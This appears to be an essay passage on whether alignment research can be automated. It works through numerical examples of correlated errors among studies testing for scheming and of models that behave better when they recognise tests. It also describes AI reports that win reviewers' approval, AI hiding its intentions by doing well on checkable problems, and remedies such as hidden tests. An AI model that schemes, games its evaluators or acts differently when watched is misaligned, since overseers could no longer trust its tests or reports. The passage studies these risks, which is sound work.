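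Finally, alignment researchers may not be able to learn from failure. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money can test it with pretend money, then with a little real money, then with more. The direct test of whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is aligned is to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

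This step seems the easiest to dispute, because researchers do learn from the failures of today's models. Griffin thinks much depends on whether those lessons still apply to far more capable systems, and on whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps. If they grow smoothly, a wrong theory might cause a minor failure in one generation before it causes a major one in the next.

### Ten studies with one assumption

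A numerical example shows the danger of connected errors. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is scheming. Ten studies look for scheming and none finds any. Each study would always clear an honest system, but would wrongly clear a scheming one half the time.

If the studies' errors are independent, all ten would clear a scheming system with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that the system is scheming is then

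(0.5 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that a scheming system would leave traces in its written reasoning, and that there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, every study clears the system whatever it is doing. If it is true, each study wrongly clears a scheming system 37.5% of the time. Any single study is exactly as good as before, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. But the probability that all ten clear a scheming system is now

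0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375¹⁰ ≈ 0.2

and the chance that the system is scheming is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about one in six.

The ten studies provide little more evidence than two independent ones would, though someone who read the reports one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. A thousand more of the same kind would leave the chance that the system is scheming at one in six, because they would all be wrong if their shared assumption were false. A single study that doesn't need the assumption would lower the chance to one in eleven if it also cleared the system, even if such a study wrongly clears half of all scheming systems.

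### Replies and proposed remedies

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build an AI that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. They can then leave the work of aligning a superintelligence to that AI. Since it would be working at a human level in their own field, they could read and understand what it does.

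This would help with arguments too advanced for people to follow, because the first automated researchers wouldn't need them. It doesn't fully answer the worry about approval, because people can understand every sentence of a report and still miss an error, particularly if training has removed the kinds of errors they usually catch.

People could also give AI-written research less weight because they know that some of it is wrong, and careful readers seem likely to do so. The main problem would then be wasted effort, with perhaps a million AI papers influencing readers only as much as a few thousand human ones. But how much less weight readers should give the studies depends on what the studies have in common. In the example above, readers should treat ten studies as roughly two, and they could work that out only if they knew about the shared assumption.

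Bowkis and colleagues discuss training AI on tasks with clear answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will also get better at related tasks that people can't judge reliably, such as designing new tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI will learn to predict a poor measure.

The other approach is to make judging easier. Two AI systems might debate a question in front of a person, or a person might divide it into smaller questions and check the answers. They doubt that current versions of these methods are enough, because some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge and the uncertainties in the answers will be correlated. They suggest borrowing a method from safety engineers, who draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. An AI could also condense a large body of research into a few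 new studies, and another AI could test them by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer studies to check and fewer hidden connections to find.

### Five conditions that helped other fields

Weather forecasters and protein scientists came to rely on opaque predictors under conditions that alignment researchers mostly lack:

| Condition | Weather forecasting | Protein structure prediction | AI research on alignment |
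|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent outcomes | Every day | About 100 targets in a CASP round | Frequent for benchmarks, none for future systems |
| Independent answers | Instruments measure the weather | Laboratories measure the structures | AI systems often do the grading |
| Tolerable errors | Usually | Usually | Not if a dangerous system is released |
| Stable conditions | Mostly | Mostly, for natural proteins | Each new model may behave differently |
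| Predictor doesn't recognise tests or try to please judges | Yes | Yes | No |

Alignment researchers have plenty of scores. The agents in the August study got one after every half-hour of training, more often than most weather forecasters do. But those scores measured proxies, whereas forecasts are scored against the weather itself. A missed storm can kill people, but the weather service survives to study the mistake and improve its next forecast.

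The last condition is new. Some learned weather models produce blurred maps because blurring improves their scores, but a forecast can't change the thermometer readings used to check it. A well-written report from an AI system, however, can persuade its reviewer. An AI system can also sometimes detect that it is being tested, which a weather model can't do, and it may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

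Suppose a system misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and on 10% of all others, and it recognises four tests out of five. It will misbehave on 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of tests, but on 10% of tasks in real use. More tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in the 2.8% figure without bringing it closer to 10%. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to notice it was being evaluated. They also call for tests that are harder to recognise.

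Researchers can partly recreate some of these conditions. To check AI agents' work often against independent answers, they can give the agents problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this, along with questions that are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for anyone else. Laboratories could mix such problems into ordinary work so that agents can't easily tell which ones have known answers. Rewarding agents for solving these problems correctly would also give them less reason to write for the reviewer's approval.

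Human reviewers could be tested in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If reviewers learned which errors they had missed, they would get the kind of feedback that the MAN/MOS programme gave rain forecasters. Lean can check any proofs. If experts can reliably check a random sample of an AI's judgements, prediction-powered inference can estimate how often those judgements are wrong.

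Stability is harder to recreate. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy problems and testing it on somewhat harder ones that people can still check, to learn how it might do on problems they can't. Going from the problems people can check to those they can't is still an extrapolation, like using a weather model to forecast a strong hurricane when its training data included none. An AI that hides its intentions could also deliberately do well on the problems people can check.

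Hidden tests can't make a catastrophic error tolerable, and ruling out rare errors takes a great many tests. If an AI researcher makes no serious mistake on 300 hidden problems, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of problems). At that rate, 10,000 studies would contain about 100 serious mistakes. The 1% limit also holds only if the hidden problems are like the real ones, and for kinds of problems nobody has solved yet, there are no known answers to test an AI against.
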